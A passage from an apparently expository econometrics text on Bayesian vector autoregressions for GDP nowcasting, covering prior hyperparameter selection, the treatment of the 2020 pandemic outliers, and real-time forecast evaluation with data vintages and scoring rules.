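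The marginal likelihood can mislead because it counts every period equally, including the earliest. In the table, the loosest prior gave the best forecast as soon as there was one figure to learn from, but its first forecast kept it from having the highest marginal likelihood. Chan, Jacobi and Zhu (2019), in *An Automated Prior Robustness Analysis in Bayesian Model Comparison*, point out that the first term depends entirely on the prior and that the other early terms depend heavily on it. A forecaster with decades of data has little reason to care how the model would have performed at the start.

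It also depends on how well the model forecasts every series. The first sample of Schorfheide and Song contains about 3,200 published figures, of which only 118 are for GDP. A value of λ could score highest because the model forecasts interest rates and prices well a month ahead, even if the GDP nowcast is slightly worse.

### Hidden monthly values

The exact formula for the marginal likelihood requires a complete table of lagged values, but the state-space model has gaps because monthly GDP is not observed. The Kalman filter could calculate the log scores despite these gaps if the coefficients were known. Because the coefficients are also unknown, the marginal likelihood is an average over all possible coefficients and monthly GDP paths, and no exact formula exists for it.

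Schorfheide and Song estimate it from the Gibbs sampler's draws. In their three-month case there are six monthly values and four published figures, so only two values are free, July and August GDP. September follows from the quarterly average. If the average is 1.7, the three months must add up to 5.1. Let W stand for the free values. Bayes' rule gives, for any W,

p(Y | λ) = p(Y, W | λ) / p(W | Y, λ)

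The numerator has an exact formula, because Y and W together make a complete data set. The denominator does not, but the Gibbs sampler produces draws from it. Schorfheide and Song therefore use a harmonic mean estimator developed by John Geweke:

1 / p(Y | λ) ≈ average over the draws of f(W) / p(Y, W | λ)

where f is a probability density that the researcher chooses. To see why this works, note that the draws occur with probability p(W | Y, λ). Multiplying the ratio by that probability gives f(W) / p(Y | λ), and f integrates to 1, so only 1 / p(Y | λ) remains.

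The choice of f determines how noisy the estimate is. If f matched the distribution of the draws exactly, every ratio would be the same and a single draw would be enough. Geweke's version uses a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of the draws and cuts off its tails, so that a few extreme draws cannot dominate the average. The estimate is harder to compute than the small case suggests, because with three quarterly series and 118 quarters, W contains at least 708 numbers, and every candidate value of λ requires its own run of the sampler.

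### Schorfheide and Song's search

Their prior has five hyperparameters: its overall tightness, the rate at which it tightens at longer lags, the strength of the prior on the shock covariances, and the strengths of two priors about the long run. In preliminary work with the quarterly VAR, the covariance prior seemed to have little effect on forecasts, so they fixed its strength at 1.

Schorfheide and Song searched for the other four hyperparameters using the first sample, which ends in July 1997. Their coarse grid had ten values each for tightness and lag decay and six for each of the two long-run priors, or 3,600 combinations. At one minute per run, that would take two and a half days. They kept the best values for the long-run priors, 2.7 and 4.3, and then tried 64 combinations of tightness and decay on a finer grid.

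The log marginal likelihood peaked at about 11,460, with an overall tightness of 0.09 and a lag decay of 4.3. In this notation, a larger number means a tighter prior. The log marginal likelihood was nearly flat for tightness between 0.05 and 0.15 and decay between 4 and 4.5, and it fell steeply outside those ranges. Its level differed noticeably between runs of the sampler, but every run peaked at a tightness of 0.09.

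The search has gaps. The fine grid stopped at a tightness of 0.15 and the next value on the coarse grid was 1.12, so the steep fall on that side could begin anywhere between them. Schorfheide and Song also chose the long-run priors from a grid with no tightness value near 0.09, so a different combination of all four might score higher.

For the quarterly VAR, which has an exact formula, they selected a tightness of 3.08 and a decay of 0.01. Taken alone, the first number suggests that the quarterly model needs 34 times as much shrinkage as the monthly one. But overall tightness fixes the prior only at the first lag. The prior standard deviation at lag l is proportional to l to the power of minus the decay, which gives the following percentages of the first lag's standard deviation:

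| Lag | Monthly VAR, decay 4.3 | Quarterly VAR, decay 0.01 | Conventional prior, decay 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 5 | 99 | 50 |
| 3 | 0.9 | Not in the model | 33 |
| 6 | 0.05 | Not in the model | 17 |

Lags 2 to 6 make up 55 of the 66 lag coefficients in each monthly equation, so the prior shrinks most of the monthly model very heavily. The quarterly prior shrinks both of its lags almost equally.

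Averaging months into quarters may explain part of this contrast. If a series follows a monthly random walk, one monthly lag is enough to forecast it. But averaging creates a correlation of about 0.21 between successive quarterly growth rates, so a quarterly VAR in levels needs two lags, with coefficients of roughly 1.21 on the first and −0.21 on the second. The value of 0.01 was also the lowest on the grid, and the next was about 0.27, so it shows only that the best decay was close to zero or below it.

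### Following the slope

A grid search becomes impractical as the number of hyperparameters grows, even with an exact formula for the marginal likelihood. With 30 values for each, three hyperparameters require 27,000 evaluations and five require 24.3 million. Chan and colleagues instead calculate the slope of the log marginal likelihood with respect to every hyperparameter and use an optimisation routine to search for the maximum.

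They obtain the slope by automatic differentiation, which breaks a calculation into elementary steps and applies the chain rule at each one. Take ln(λ² + 1) at λ = 2. The computer squares λ to get 4, with a slope of 2λ, which is also 4. It adds 1 to get 5, which leaves the slope unchanged. It then takes the logarithm, which divides the slope by 5 to give 0.8. The result is exact apart from rounding, and nobody has to derive a formula for the slope of the whole calculation.

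They tested the method on a quarterly VAR with 18 US series from 1959 to 2018. The times for one search were as follows:

| Hyperparameters | Grid, 30 values each | Grid, 60 values each | Gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 seconds | 138 seconds | 27 seconds |
| 5 | 4.5 hours | 5.8 days | 32 seconds |

The grid times for five hyperparameters are exactly 900 and 3,600 times those for three, so they appear to be calculated rather than measured. The climb is still faster with five hyperparameters, but the coarse grid was faster with three. The climb is also more likely than a grid to stop at a local peak, although starting it from several points reduces that risk.

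The best variance at the first lag was 0.051, almost exactly the conventional 0.05. The best decay was 3.2, much higher than the usual 1. These decays are powers applied to the variance, and the equivalent powers for the standard deviation are 1.6 and 0.5, respectively. Raising the decay from 1 to 3.2 lowers the second lag's prior standard deviation from 71 to 33 percent of the first lag's.

The decay is much faster than in Schorfheide and Song's quarterly VAR, but the two results are compatible because Chan and colleagues use growth rates or changes for most series, and the first lag of a growth rate already contains the second lag of the level. A levels model with coefficients of 1.21 and −0.21 on its first two lags is the same as a growth-rate model with one lag and a coefficient of 0.21.

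They then forecast each quarter from 1985 to 2018, choosing the hyperparameters again each time from the data up to that point. The table gives the one-quarter-ahead RMSE relative to that of the conventional prior.

| Series | 3 hyperparameters optimised | 5 hyperparameters optimised |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Consumer price inflation | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Federal funds rate | 0.89 | 0.86 |
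| Unemployment rate | 0.93 | 0.91 |

The gains agree with an earlier comparison by Carriero, Clark and Marcellino, but they are small for GDP. A nowcast might gain even less, since it can use figures for the current quarter in place of some of what it would otherwise predict from lags.

The two additional hyperparameters, which control the prior on the shock covariances, illustrate the problem with early periods. Over the full sample, optimising the first three raised the log marginal likelihood by 123, and adding the other two raised it by another 179. In the forecast test, the corresponding gains in the joint log score were 0.909 and 0.128 per quarter, or about 124 and 17 over 136 quarters. Most of the 179 points therefore probably came from before 1985, when the model had less data on the covariances. For GDP growth alone, optimising all five hyperparameters raised the log score by 0.009,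 slightly less than the 0.012 gained by optimising three. Chan and colleagues suggest that values chosen for the joint forecast of all 18 series may not be the best for each one.

This version of the gradient method needs the exact formula. It therefore suits the stacked and cube-root forms better than the state-space form, because the first two estimate their coefficients without hidden monthly values. Automatic differentiation can also measure how much a forecast changes with the prior.

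### Giving the hyperparameters their own prior

A single best value hides the fact that other values may be nearly as good. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2015), in *Prior Selection for Vector Autoregressions*, treat λ as another unknown with a prior p(λ). Its posterior is

p(λ | Y) ∝ p(Y | λ) × p(λ)

and the forecast averages over it:

p(y(T+1) | Y) = ∫ p(y(T+1) | Y, λ) p(λ | Y) dλ

This procedure averages the forecasts from different values of λ, weighted by their posterior probabilities, instead of selecting one value by maximisation. If three values are equally likely a priori and have log marginal likelihoods of 11,460, 11,459 and 11,456, their posterior probabilities are 72, 27 and 1 percent. With a flat p(λ), the most probable value is also the one with the highest marginal likelihood, and Schorfheide and Song regard their use of the maximum as an approximation to this average.

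In long samples, using only the most probable tightness value is often a good approximation to averaging over all of them. A difference of 5 log points over 355 months is only 0.014 per month in the log score, too little to notice in the forecasts, but it makes one value about 150 times as probable as the other. The posterior can therefore be concentrated even where the surface looks flat on a plot covering hundreds of log points. Averaging matters more when the sample is shorter or the candidates are close. In Gustafsson and Villani's US test, using only the most probable value would have ignored a third of the probability.

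Estimating λ inside the sampler also avoids the harmonic mean calculation. Cimadomo and colleagues draw the hyperparameters right after drawing the missing monthly values, when the data set has no gaps and the exact formula applies.

The resulting forecast distribution can still be too narrow, because it includes uncertainty only about the hyperparameters the forecaster chose to estimate. Cimadomo and colleagues estimate overall tightness and the strength of the sum-of-coefficients prior, but they fix the lag decay at its conventional value of 1 (in terms of standard deviations). Schorfheide and Song's search gave 4.3 in a monthly model with fewer lags. If the best decay is fast, fixing it at a slow rate leaves the prior on the long lags too loose. The sampler can then tighten it only by drawing a smaller λ, which also tightens the prior on the first lag.

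Hidden monthly values can also slow the sampler. A tight prior produces paths of monthly GDP that resemble random walks, and these paths make a tight prior more probable in the next step, so successive draws of λ may be highly correlated.

### Choosing by past forecasts

A forecaster who cares only about GDP can choose λ by the accuracy of past GDP nowcasts:

λ̂ = the λ with the lowest √[ (1/N) × Σ (nowcast(λ) − outcome)² ]

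The sum covers the last N quarters, and each nowcast uses only data from before its outcome. Replacing the RMSE with the average log score evaluates the whole distribution. This procedure targets the forecaster's actual goal and does not reward accuracy for share prices or for the 1960s. It requires a lot of computation, because the forecaster has to re-estimate the model for every past date and every candidate value.

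The main weakness is the small number of outcomes, since ten years of data contain only 40 quarterly GDP figures. Suppose one value of λ gives nowcasts with an RMSE of 2 points, and another gives the same nowcasts plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The second value's expected squared error is only 0.09 higher. Over 40 quarters, the standard error of that difference is about 0.19, so the second value would have the lower RMSE roughly one time in three. Choosing it would do little harm in this example, because the true RMSEs differ by only 1 percent.

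Choosing the shrinkage value with the lowest RMSE over past quarters is less reliable when those quarters were unusual. A value chosen over a decade of steady growth may be wrong for a recession. The lowest RMSE is also too optimistic as a guide to future accuracy, because it is partly due to luck. A fair test has to use later quarters that were not used to choose the value.

### Choosing again as new data arrive

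Schorfheide and Song repeated their search on samples ending in October 2000, September 2003, August 2006 and January 2010. The best values hardly changed, so they used the original ones for all their forecasts. The search could not detect small shifts because it tried only five values each for tightness and decay. The nearest alternatives to a decay of 4.3 were 3.5 and 4.8.

Chan and colleagues chose the strength of shrinkage again every quarter. They describe its variation over time as substantial, with an apparent break around the 2007–2009 recession. For the lag coefficients, the break was small in practical terms. The best prior variance at the first lag rose from about 0.039 to 0.043, which would raise the weight on the data from 0.49 to 0.52 for a coefficient with a standard error of 0.2. The two hyperparameters for the shock covariances fell substantially at the same time, which means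 less shrinkage there too.

Choosing λ again after every release also has a drawback, because a change in λ can move the nowcast even when the new figure matches the forecast. A reasonable compromise is to choose it once a year, after the annual revisions to GDP and employment have changed several years of data at once. A model that estimates λ inside the Gibbs sampler updates it at every re-estimation, so its users need to hold the posterior fixed between re-estimations to separate the effect of new data on the nowcast from the effect of changes in λ.

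Both tests end before 2020, when a few months of extreme figures added very large negative terms to the sum of log scores.

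## Handling extreme observations such as those of 2020

US payroll employment fell by about 15 percent in April 2020, nearly 16 times the largest monthly fall before the pandemic (Carriero, Clark and colleagues, 2022, *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility*). The unemployment rate rose by 10 percentage points in the same month, about a hundred times its typical monthly change, according to Lenza and Primiceri (2020) in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*. A handful of such observations can distort a BVAR's coefficients, its prior and the amount of shrinkage that appears to fit best. These observations remain in every later sample, so forecasters still have to decide how to handle them.

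### How a few months distort the estimates

Suppose a forecaster predicts this month's growth in industrial production from last month's, with both measured in standard deviations from the average. Over 300 ordinary months, the sum of x² is 300 and the sum of xy is 90, so least squares gives a coefficient of 0.30. Then growth drops to −20 and rebounds to 5 a month later. The rebound month adds (−20)² = 400 to the first sum and −20 × 5 = −100 to the second:

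(90 − 100) / (300 + 400) = −0.01

That single month outweighs the previous 300 and eliminates the estimated relationship. The prior does little to prevent this, because a prior standard deviation of 0.2 is equivalent to an artificial observation that adds 25 to the denominator, while the rebound month adds 400. If growth had followed its usual pattern and come in at −6, the same month would have confirmed the coefficient of 0.30 very precisely. Extreme months distort the estimates when they depart from the pattern in the rest of the sample, as they did when governments closed and reopened businesses.

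In this example, the damage comes from the month after the collapse, when the −20 is a lagged value. Lenza and Primiceri's monthly VAR has 13 lags, so the figures for April 2020 stay on the right-hand side of its equations through May 2021. Deleting only the equations for April 2020 would leave most of the problem.

Extreme months also change the Minnesota prior, which divides the prior variance of the coefficients on each lagged variable by that variable's residual variance. Hartwig (2022), in *Bayesian VARs and prior calibration in times of COVID-19*, found in quarterly US data that extending the sample from the end of 2019 to the first quarter of 2022 multiplied the residual standard deviation by 6.46 for employment, 4.79 for unemployment and 2.31 for GDP, but only 1.13 for consumer prices. For a given shock variance in the equation being estimated, the prior variance of the coefficients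 on lagged employment therefore falls by a factor of 6.46², or about 42, so a prior standard deviation of 0.2 becomes 0.03.

This nearly removes employment from the equation for prices. Hartwig found that the recalibrated prior kept a 20-variable model from capturing the build-up of inflation in 2021. But the prior improved forecasts of real activity early in the pandemic, because the weaker dynamics carried less of the collapse into the forecasts.

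When Lenza and Primiceri treated March to May 2020 as ordinary data, the estimate of λ, which controls the prior's overall tightness, became much larger because only large coefficients could fit such swings. The prior then shrank the coefficients much less, and the model's response to a surprise in unemployment became explosive. A larger λ loosens the prior on every series, including prices and interest rates, whose residuals hardly changed, so it does not simply cancel the tightening that Hartwig found.

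### Keeping the prior's scale stable

Hartwig's remedy is to measure the size of the residuals in a way that a few extreme values cannot affect. The scaled median absolute deviation is

1.4826 × median of |residual − median residual|

where the constant makes the result match the standard deviation for normal data. For residuals of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the standard deviation is 1.41 and this measure is 1.48. If the last residual is 30 instead of 2, the standard deviation jumps to 12.2 but the measure stays at 1.48.

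The residuals should also come from a median regression, which minimises absolute rather than squared errors. The table shows how much the estimated scale for employment grew between the end of 2019 and early 2022 under each combination.

| Residuals from | Standard deviation | Median absolute deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | × 6.46 | × 1.38 |
| Median regression | × 7.71 | × 0.96 |

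Median regression alone makes the problem worse. Its fit does not shift toward the extreme quarters, so their residuals are even larger, and the standard deviation squares those residuals.

In normal times, the robust scale works about as well as the standard one. On data up to 2019, both priors raised the log marginal likelihood of a six-variable BVAR by about 75 points compared with a weak prior. On data up to early 2022, the robust prior still raised it by 66 points, while the standard prior lowered it by 20. Switching to the robust scale also improved models that allow for extreme shocks, so the prior's scale still matters in those models.

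### Leaving months out or giving them less weight

Schorfheide and Song kept their eleven-variable model unchanged and excluded the extreme months from estimation. The state-space form makes this easy because the sampler can treat those months as missing data, which also removes the extreme values from the lags. For the forecasts they published from April 2020 to August 2021, they ended the estimation sample in January 2020. For later work, they recommend dropping only March to June 2020.

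Lenza and Primiceri keep the months but allow their shocks to be larger:

x(t) = c + Φ₁ x(t−1) + … + Φₚ x(t−p) + s(t) u(t)

The factor s(t) is 1 until February 2020 and has separate values for March, April and May. After k further months it is

s = 1 + (s_May − 1) ρᵏ

where ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the shocks return to normal. Dividing the whole equation by s(t) gives an ordinary VAR in which each month has a weight of 1/s(t)². In the regression example, a factor of 10 for the rebound month reduces its contributions to 4 and −1, and the coefficient becomes 89/304, or 0.29.

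The estimated factors were about 17 for March, 70 for April and 20 for May. April 2020 therefore had about 1/4,900 of the weight of a normal month, and the estimated dynamics were very similar to those from data ending in February.

In *Pandemic Priors*, Cascaldi-Garcia (2023) adds a dummy variable for each pandemic month. If the dummy's coefficient has a prior variance k times the usual shock variance, the month is treated as if its shock variance were (1 + k) times the usual one. A very large k effectively drops the month, and k = 0 treats it like any other. Cascaldi-Garcia found that the best setting discounts most, but not all, of the information in the pandemic months.

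These methods give similar coefficients but differ in how much uncertainty they attach to the next forecast. Dropping the extreme months assumes that shocks return to normal size at once. With Lenza and Primiceri's estimates and a ρ of 0.8, shocks would still be about 16 times their normal size in June 2020 and 2.3 times in May 2021. The sample in their 2020 version ended in May of that year, so the value of ρ came entirely from its prior. They wrote in that version that dropping the months "vastly underestimates uncertainty". In the journal version, Lenza and Primiceri (2022), *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020*, they wrote only that it may do so.

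Schorfheide and Song could check this against another year of data. They compared four treatments in forecasts made in January and July 2021.

| Treatment of 2020 | Median forecasts | 90 percent intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Included as ordinary data | Close to the Survey of Professional Forecasters | Wider than with either exclusion |
| Estimation ends in January 2020 | Very similar | Narrowest |
| March–June 2020 dropped | Very similar | Slightly wider than the narrowest |
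| Shock variance scaled up | Slightly higher for GDP in January, slightly lower in July | Widest by far |

They judged the scaled-up intervals for GDP unreasonably wide, because the estimated ρ was so high that the shocks shrank too slowly. That favours dropping the months, but only with hindsight, since nobody could know in June 2020 how soon the economy would stabilise.

Including the extreme months did surprisingly little harm to the median forecasts by 2021. In May 2020, including them had badly distorted the forecasts, putting median GDP more than 40 percent below its level at the end of 2019. Schorfheide and Song's choice of prior may explain part of the later stability. They kept the hyperparameters they had chosen before the pandemic and scaled the prior with data from before the sample, so the 2020 observations affected neither.

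### Shocks whose size changes over time

Stochastic volatility lets the size of shocks vary throughout the sample, without the forecaster having to name the unusual months. In the usual version, the logarithm of each series' shock variance, λ(t) (a different quantity from the prior's tightness), follows a random walk:

ln λ(t) = ln λ(t−1) + e(t)

Months with a high variance get less weight in estimating the coefficients, as in Lenza and Primiceri's method. But a variance that follows a random walk has no tendency to fall back, so after one extreme month the model predicts extreme shocks for years.

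Carriero and colleagues add an outlier term that can raise volatility for a single month. Leaving aside the correlation between series, the shock becomes

u(t) = √λ(t) × o(t) × ε(t)

where ε(t) is a standard normal draw. The factor o(t) is usually 1, but with a small probability it takes a value between 2 and 20. Their preferred version has a further factor for smaller and more frequent outliers. Each series has its own factors, whereas Lenza and Primiceri scale all the shocks together, including those to prices that barely moved.

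The models were tested on 16 monthly US series, which do not include GDP. Before the pandemic, the estimated volatility of payroll growth was below 10 in every model. With plain stochastic volatility, the estimate rose to nearly 60 in April 2020 and was still around 20 in September. With the outlier terms, it jumped to about 90 in April, but the lasting part of the volatility never went much above 12.

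The median forecast of annualized payroll growth for May 2020 was −136 percent with constant variance (possible because growth is measured in logarithms), −17.8 percent with plain stochastic volatility and −20.1 percent with the outlier terms. Plain stochastic volatility therefore removed most of the distortion in the point forecast, but its intervals were typically even wider than those of the constant-variance model. Adding the outlier terms made the intervals much narrower.

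Adding variables can also limit the problem. Hartwig tested models in which all series share one volatility factor. With six variables, the forecast intervals could become very wide during the pandemic, but with 20 they soon narrowed because many of the added series quickly returned to normal. With 20 variables, the models that allowed for large shocks were about equally accurate, although the 20-variable version of Lenza and Primiceri's model did best overall.

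### Regression trees in place of linear equations

Huber, Koop and colleagues (2020), in *Nowcasting in a Pandemic using Non-Parametric Mixed Frequency VARs*, replace the linear equations with flexible functions:

x(t) = F(x(t−1), …, x(t−p)) + u(t)

Each equation in F is a sum of 250 regression trees. A tree sorts the months by yes-or-no questions and gives every month in the same final group the same fitted value. In a single tree fitted to German GDP growth, adding the first half of 2020 put a new question at the top, whether industrial production had fallen by more than about 17 percent in the previous month. The six pandemic months went into one branch, and the rest of the tree did not change. In a linear regression, the same months would have changed the coefficients that apply to every other month.

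Monthly GDP is unobserved, and the Kalman filter needs linear equations to estimate it. In each round of the sampler, Huber and colleagues therefore find the linear VAR closest to the tree-based function F and use it to draw monthly GDP. They then use the trees themselves for the nowcast.

A prior keeps each tree small and gives the sum of the trees a standard deviation equal to a quarter of the range of the data, so one extreme month makes this prior looser. The standard Minnesota prior instead becomes tighter on the lags of any series with extreme values. The looser prior and branches that contain only a few months together produce wide intervals when economic conditions have little precedent.

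Huber and colleagues compared the trees with a linear mixed-frequency VAR for four countries, using real-time data from 2011 onward. The table shows the nowcasts for the third month of each quarter, with the trees' result first and the linear model's second. Growth rates are quarterly, and the log scores are summed over all quarters.

| Country | RMSE to end of 2019 | RMSE to mid-2020 | Log score to end of 2019 | Log score to mid-2020 |
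|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.54 / 0.54 | 1.61 / 1.00 | −46 / −67 | −86 / −144 |
| Spain | 0.35 / 0.40 | 2.81 / 2.96 | −27 / −90 | −368 / −682 |
| France | 0.31 / 0.30 | 2.06 / 1.50 | −33 / −49 | −753 / −1,142 |
| Italy | 0.30 / 0.33 | 1.76 / 1.56 | −7 / −27 | −314 / −593 |

The tree-based model had better log scores than the linear model in all four countries, but once 2020 is included, its point nowcasts were worse in three of them. Its advantage is mainly in the width and shape of the predictive distribution, although its intervals were still too narrow. The linear model had a constant shock variance and no special treatment of 2020, so the comparison cannot show whether using trees is better than dropping four months of data.

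Forecasters still handle 2020 in different ways. The October 2024 version of Schorfheide and Song's paper still excludes the crisis months from estimation. Clark, Huber and Koop (2025), in *A Flexible Approach to Augmenting a Bayesian VAR with Nonlinear Factors*, add a few tree-based functions, shared by all the series, to a linear VAR. They keep the shock variance constant because earlier tree-based models with constant variance gave forecast distributions almost as accurate as those from models with stochastic volatility. They mention stochastic volatility and outlier terms as possible extensions.

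### Nowcasting while the crisis is happening

A nowcast can still be poor when the coefficients are good, because the forecast also starts from the extreme figures. In the regression example, a forecaster who keeps the coefficient at 0.30 still multiplies it by −20 and predicts growth of −6 for the month in which growth was 5. Similarly, all three of Carriero and colleagues' forecasts for May 2020 predicted a fall in payroll employment, but it rose.

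The delay in monthly data that affected the first-quarter nowcasts of Cimadomo and colleagues also affected Schorfheide and Song's forecasts. On 30 April 2020, when most of their monthly series ended in March, their median forecast for second-quarter GDP growth was −2.8 percent, not annualised. The actual figure was −9.4 percent. A month later, with the April figures included, the model projected that the shock would have effects lasting for years, as the shocks of earlier recessions had. It predicted that GDP would stay 15 to 20 percent below its December 2019 level until the end of 2021, but GDP was back at its pre-pandemic level by then. The Survey of Professional Forecasters did much better in those months, presumably because its members could use judgement and other data. From July 2020, the model's forecasts were about as accurate as the survey's.

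One response is to remove the extreme figures from the starting point as well. Carriero and colleagues tried this in a version that treats figures as missing if they are more than five times the interquartile range from the series' median. The rule does not flag the unemployment rate in 2020, despite its record jump. Its forecasts were much better behaved than those with constant variance, but their intervals were often very narrow. From March 2020 to February 2021, this version's total log score was about 950 points below that of plain stochastic volatility.

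For a nowcast, it makes more sense to exclude the April 2020 figures when estimating the coefficients but include them when running the filter, as Schorfheide and Song did. Deleting them entirely would be a mistake, because April's output is part of second-quarter GDP and the April figures are the best available evidence of how far GDP fell.

More timely data can improve a nowcast more than better treatment of old data. Huber and colleagues added counts of new Covid-19 infections and Google's data on people's movements to their tree model, setting both to zero before 2020. For the April nowcast of second-quarter GDP, the log score rose from −350 to −4 in Germany and from −1,919 to −9 in France. Part of the gain came from wider predictive distributions, because two series with only six months of data add a lot of uncertainty. By May, the model without these series scored between −4 and −7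 in all four countries, since its data included the first extreme figures.

### How one recession can decide a comparison

Huber and colleagues' results include 12 comparisons of RMSE, one for each combination of country and month of the quarter. The trees had the lower RMSE in 10 of them up to the end of 2019, but in only 4 when two more quarters were added.

In the Italian nowcasts for the third month of the quarter, the trees' total squared error was 3.2 (36 × 0.297²) over the 36 quarters up to 2019 and 117.4 (38 × 1.758²) over the 38 quarters up to mid-2020. The first two quarters of 2020 therefore produced 97 percent of the total for the trees, and they produced 96 percent for the linear model. As a result, the RMSE for the whole period reflects very little of how either model performed in the other 36 quarters.

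A few extreme observations can dominate log scores even more. In a normal distribution, an outcome z standard deviations from the mean lowers the log score by z²/2. In Italy, the first half of 2020 lowered the tree model's score by about 307 points and the linear model's by 566. If one quarter caused each loss, the outcome was about 25 standard deviations from the tree model's forecast and 34 from the linear model's. Both models gave the outcome almost no probability, so the gap of 259 points is a poor measure of how much more useful the tree model was.

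Extreme observations can also widen the gap between two models' scores while weakening the evidence that one model is better. In France, the trees' lead in the third-month log score was 16 points up to 2019, which was statistically significant at the 10 percent level. With 2020 included, the lead grew to 388 points but was no longer significant, because nearly all of it came from two quarters.

Schorfheide and Song advise forecasters to judge the first months of the pandemic separately, since later months are probably a better guide to future accuracy. Leaving out recessions altogether would hide how a model performs when policymakers most need a nowcast, so results both with and without those months are worth reporting. Carriero and colleagues reported both for their model with outlier terms. It fitted much better than plain stochastic volatility from March 2020 to February 2021, but the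 two fitted about equally well when March to June 2020 was excluded. Plain stochastic volatility fitted best in the calm years from 1985 to 2007.

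## Testing accuracy on the data available at the time

Testing a model on revised data that forecasters did not have can make it look more accurate than it is. For example, the benchmark revision of February 2026 turned the job gain of January 2025 into a loss. A model tested on today's data would be credited for reacting to that loss, even though nobody could see it at the time. A real-time test prevents this by using, for each past date, only the data vintage available on that date.

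### Rebuilding the vintages

For each past date, the researcher collects every series as it stood at the time, estimates the model on that data set alone and stores the nowcast. Schorfheide and Song did this for the last day of each of the 151 months from July 1997 to January 2010. They took their eleven series from ALFRED, an archive of past data vintages at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The Philadelphia Fed keeps a similar archive. Its successive monthly vintages contain the advance, second and third estimates of each quarter's GDP, according to *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data* (2026).

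Schorfheide and Song dropped four of the 151 data sets because the vintages for consumer spending and fixed investment were incomplete. In some other vintages, where these series began only in 1990 or 1995, they used growth rates from the latest data to extend the series backward. The test therefore included some revised figures, but only for years well before the forecasts.

Schorfheide and Song made another exception by giving both models some consumer spending figures a few days early. In 28 of the data sets for the first month of a quarter, the previous month's figure was not yet out on the forecast date. Without it, the quarterly VAR would have had no average for the last completed quarter, which would have put it at a severe disadvantage.

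Definitions and units also change between vintages. McCracken and colleagues used 388 monthly vintages, from January 1985 to April 2017, during which industrial production changed its base year seven times. A forecast of its level in one base year can't be compared directly with an outcome in another, so they converted the figures back. They also had to join two versions of retail sales, because the Census Bureau introduced a new series in 2001 that went back only to 1992.

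A pseudo real-time test avoids this work by taking today's data and deleting whatever was unpublished on each past date. It reproduces the ragged edge but not the revisions. *Benchmarking Econometric and Machine Learning Methodologies in Nowcasting* (Hopp, 2022) compared 12 methods for US GDP growth in this way. The two best were a mixed-frequency BVAR and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network designed for sequences. The table gives their average absolute errors relative to those of a model that used only past GDP data.

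| Test period | BVAR | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 1972–1983, average over five forecast dates per quarter | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 2005–2010, average over five forecast dates per quarter | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| 2016–2021, two months before the forecast period | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| 2016–2021, one month before the forecast period | 0.69 | 0.25 |

The comparison somewhat favours the BVAR, because Hopp re-estimated it as new data arrived but kept the network's parameters fixed throughout each test period. All the methods also used revised data, which helps a method more if it relies heavily on indicators with large revisions. The ranking could therefore be different with the data available at the time.

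### Grouping forecasts by what was known

A nowcast made in January uses far less data on the current quarter than one made in March, so an average over all forecast dates hides the value of monthly data. Schorfheide and Song therefore sort their forecasts into three groups by month of the quarter. Forecasts in the first group use no current-quarter data on employment, production and prices, those in the second use one month of it, and those in the third use two. Each group contains about 50 forecasts.

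Updating forecasts more often tests their accuracy in more detail. Cimadomo and colleagues rebuilt the data as they stood each Friday from the start of 2005 to the first quarter of 2018. McCracken and colleagues updated their forecasts whenever one of their 12 monthly indicators or GDP was released, producing 49 forecasts for each quarter. They re-estimated the model only once a month, so within a month the forecast changed only because of new figures.

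### Which release counts as the truth

McCracken and colleagues measured errors against the advance estimate of GDP. Schorfheide and Song used the vintage of January 2012 for every quarter.

One argument for testing nowcasts against the first release is that people are waiting for that figure. If a central bank or an investor acts on the advance estimate, an error in predicting it costs them money. The first release also uses the same definitions as the forecaster's data, whereas a later release may follow a comprehensive update that nobody could have foreseen.

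The argument for testing nowcasts against a later release is that policymakers want to know how the economy is doing, and later estimates use more complete source data. However, the latest vintage combines figures that have been revised for different lengths of time. By January 2012, statisticians had been revising the figures for 1997 for 14 years but those for late 2009 for only two. Using the estimates available after a fixed delay, such as six months after each date, gives every period the same time for revision and still leaves time for the early corrections.

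The choice affects how far apart two models appear to be. The error against a later release is

forecast − later release = (forecast − first release) − revision

If the revision is unrelated to the error in the first bracket and averages zero, then

RMSE against later release = √[ (RMSE against first release)² + (standard deviation of revision)² ]

BEA's average revision of 1.2 percentage points between the advance and latest estimates corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.5 if revisions are normally distributed. A model with an RMSE of 1.5 against the advance estimate is 25 percent more accurate than one with an RMSE of 2.0. Against the latest estimate, their RMSEs rise to 2.12 and 2.50 if revisions are uncorrelated with the models' errors, and the advantage shrinks to 15 percent. The US test by Ankargren and colleagues fits this pattern, with a relative RMSE for the Minnesota prior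 of 0.83 against the second published GDP figures and 0.90 against the latest ones.

Changing the target can also reverse the ranking of models if one model's nowcasts partly predict the revisions, for instance because its indicators contain information that is included in the GDP figures only later.

### Scoring the whole distribution

Because a few extreme quarters can dominate the log score, McCracken and colleagues used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better:

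CRPS = E|ŷ − y| − ½ E|ŷ − ŷ′|

Here y is the outcome, and ŷ and ŷ′ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution. The first term is the average distance between a draw and the outcome. The second term subtracts half the average distance between the two draws, so that a forecaster has no reason to exaggerate certainty. For a single-number forecast, the CRPS is the absolute error.

In the earlier example, growth was 4.3 percent and the forecast was centred on 3.5 percent. The CRPS is 0.48 when the forecast's standard deviation is 1, 0.58 when it is 0.4 and 0.79 when it is 3, so the three forecasts rank in the same order as under the log score. The two scores differ for extreme outcomes, because the CRPS penalty grows in proportion to the outcome's distance from the forecast, while the log score penalty grows with the square of that distance. An outcome 25 standard deviations away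 raises the CRPS only to about 24 standard deviations.

Both scores compare models with each other. A researcher can check whether a single model's probabilities are right by calculating the share of each forecast distribution that lay below the outcome. If they are right, a fifth of these shares should fall between 0 and 20 percent, another fifth between 20 and 40 percent, and so on.

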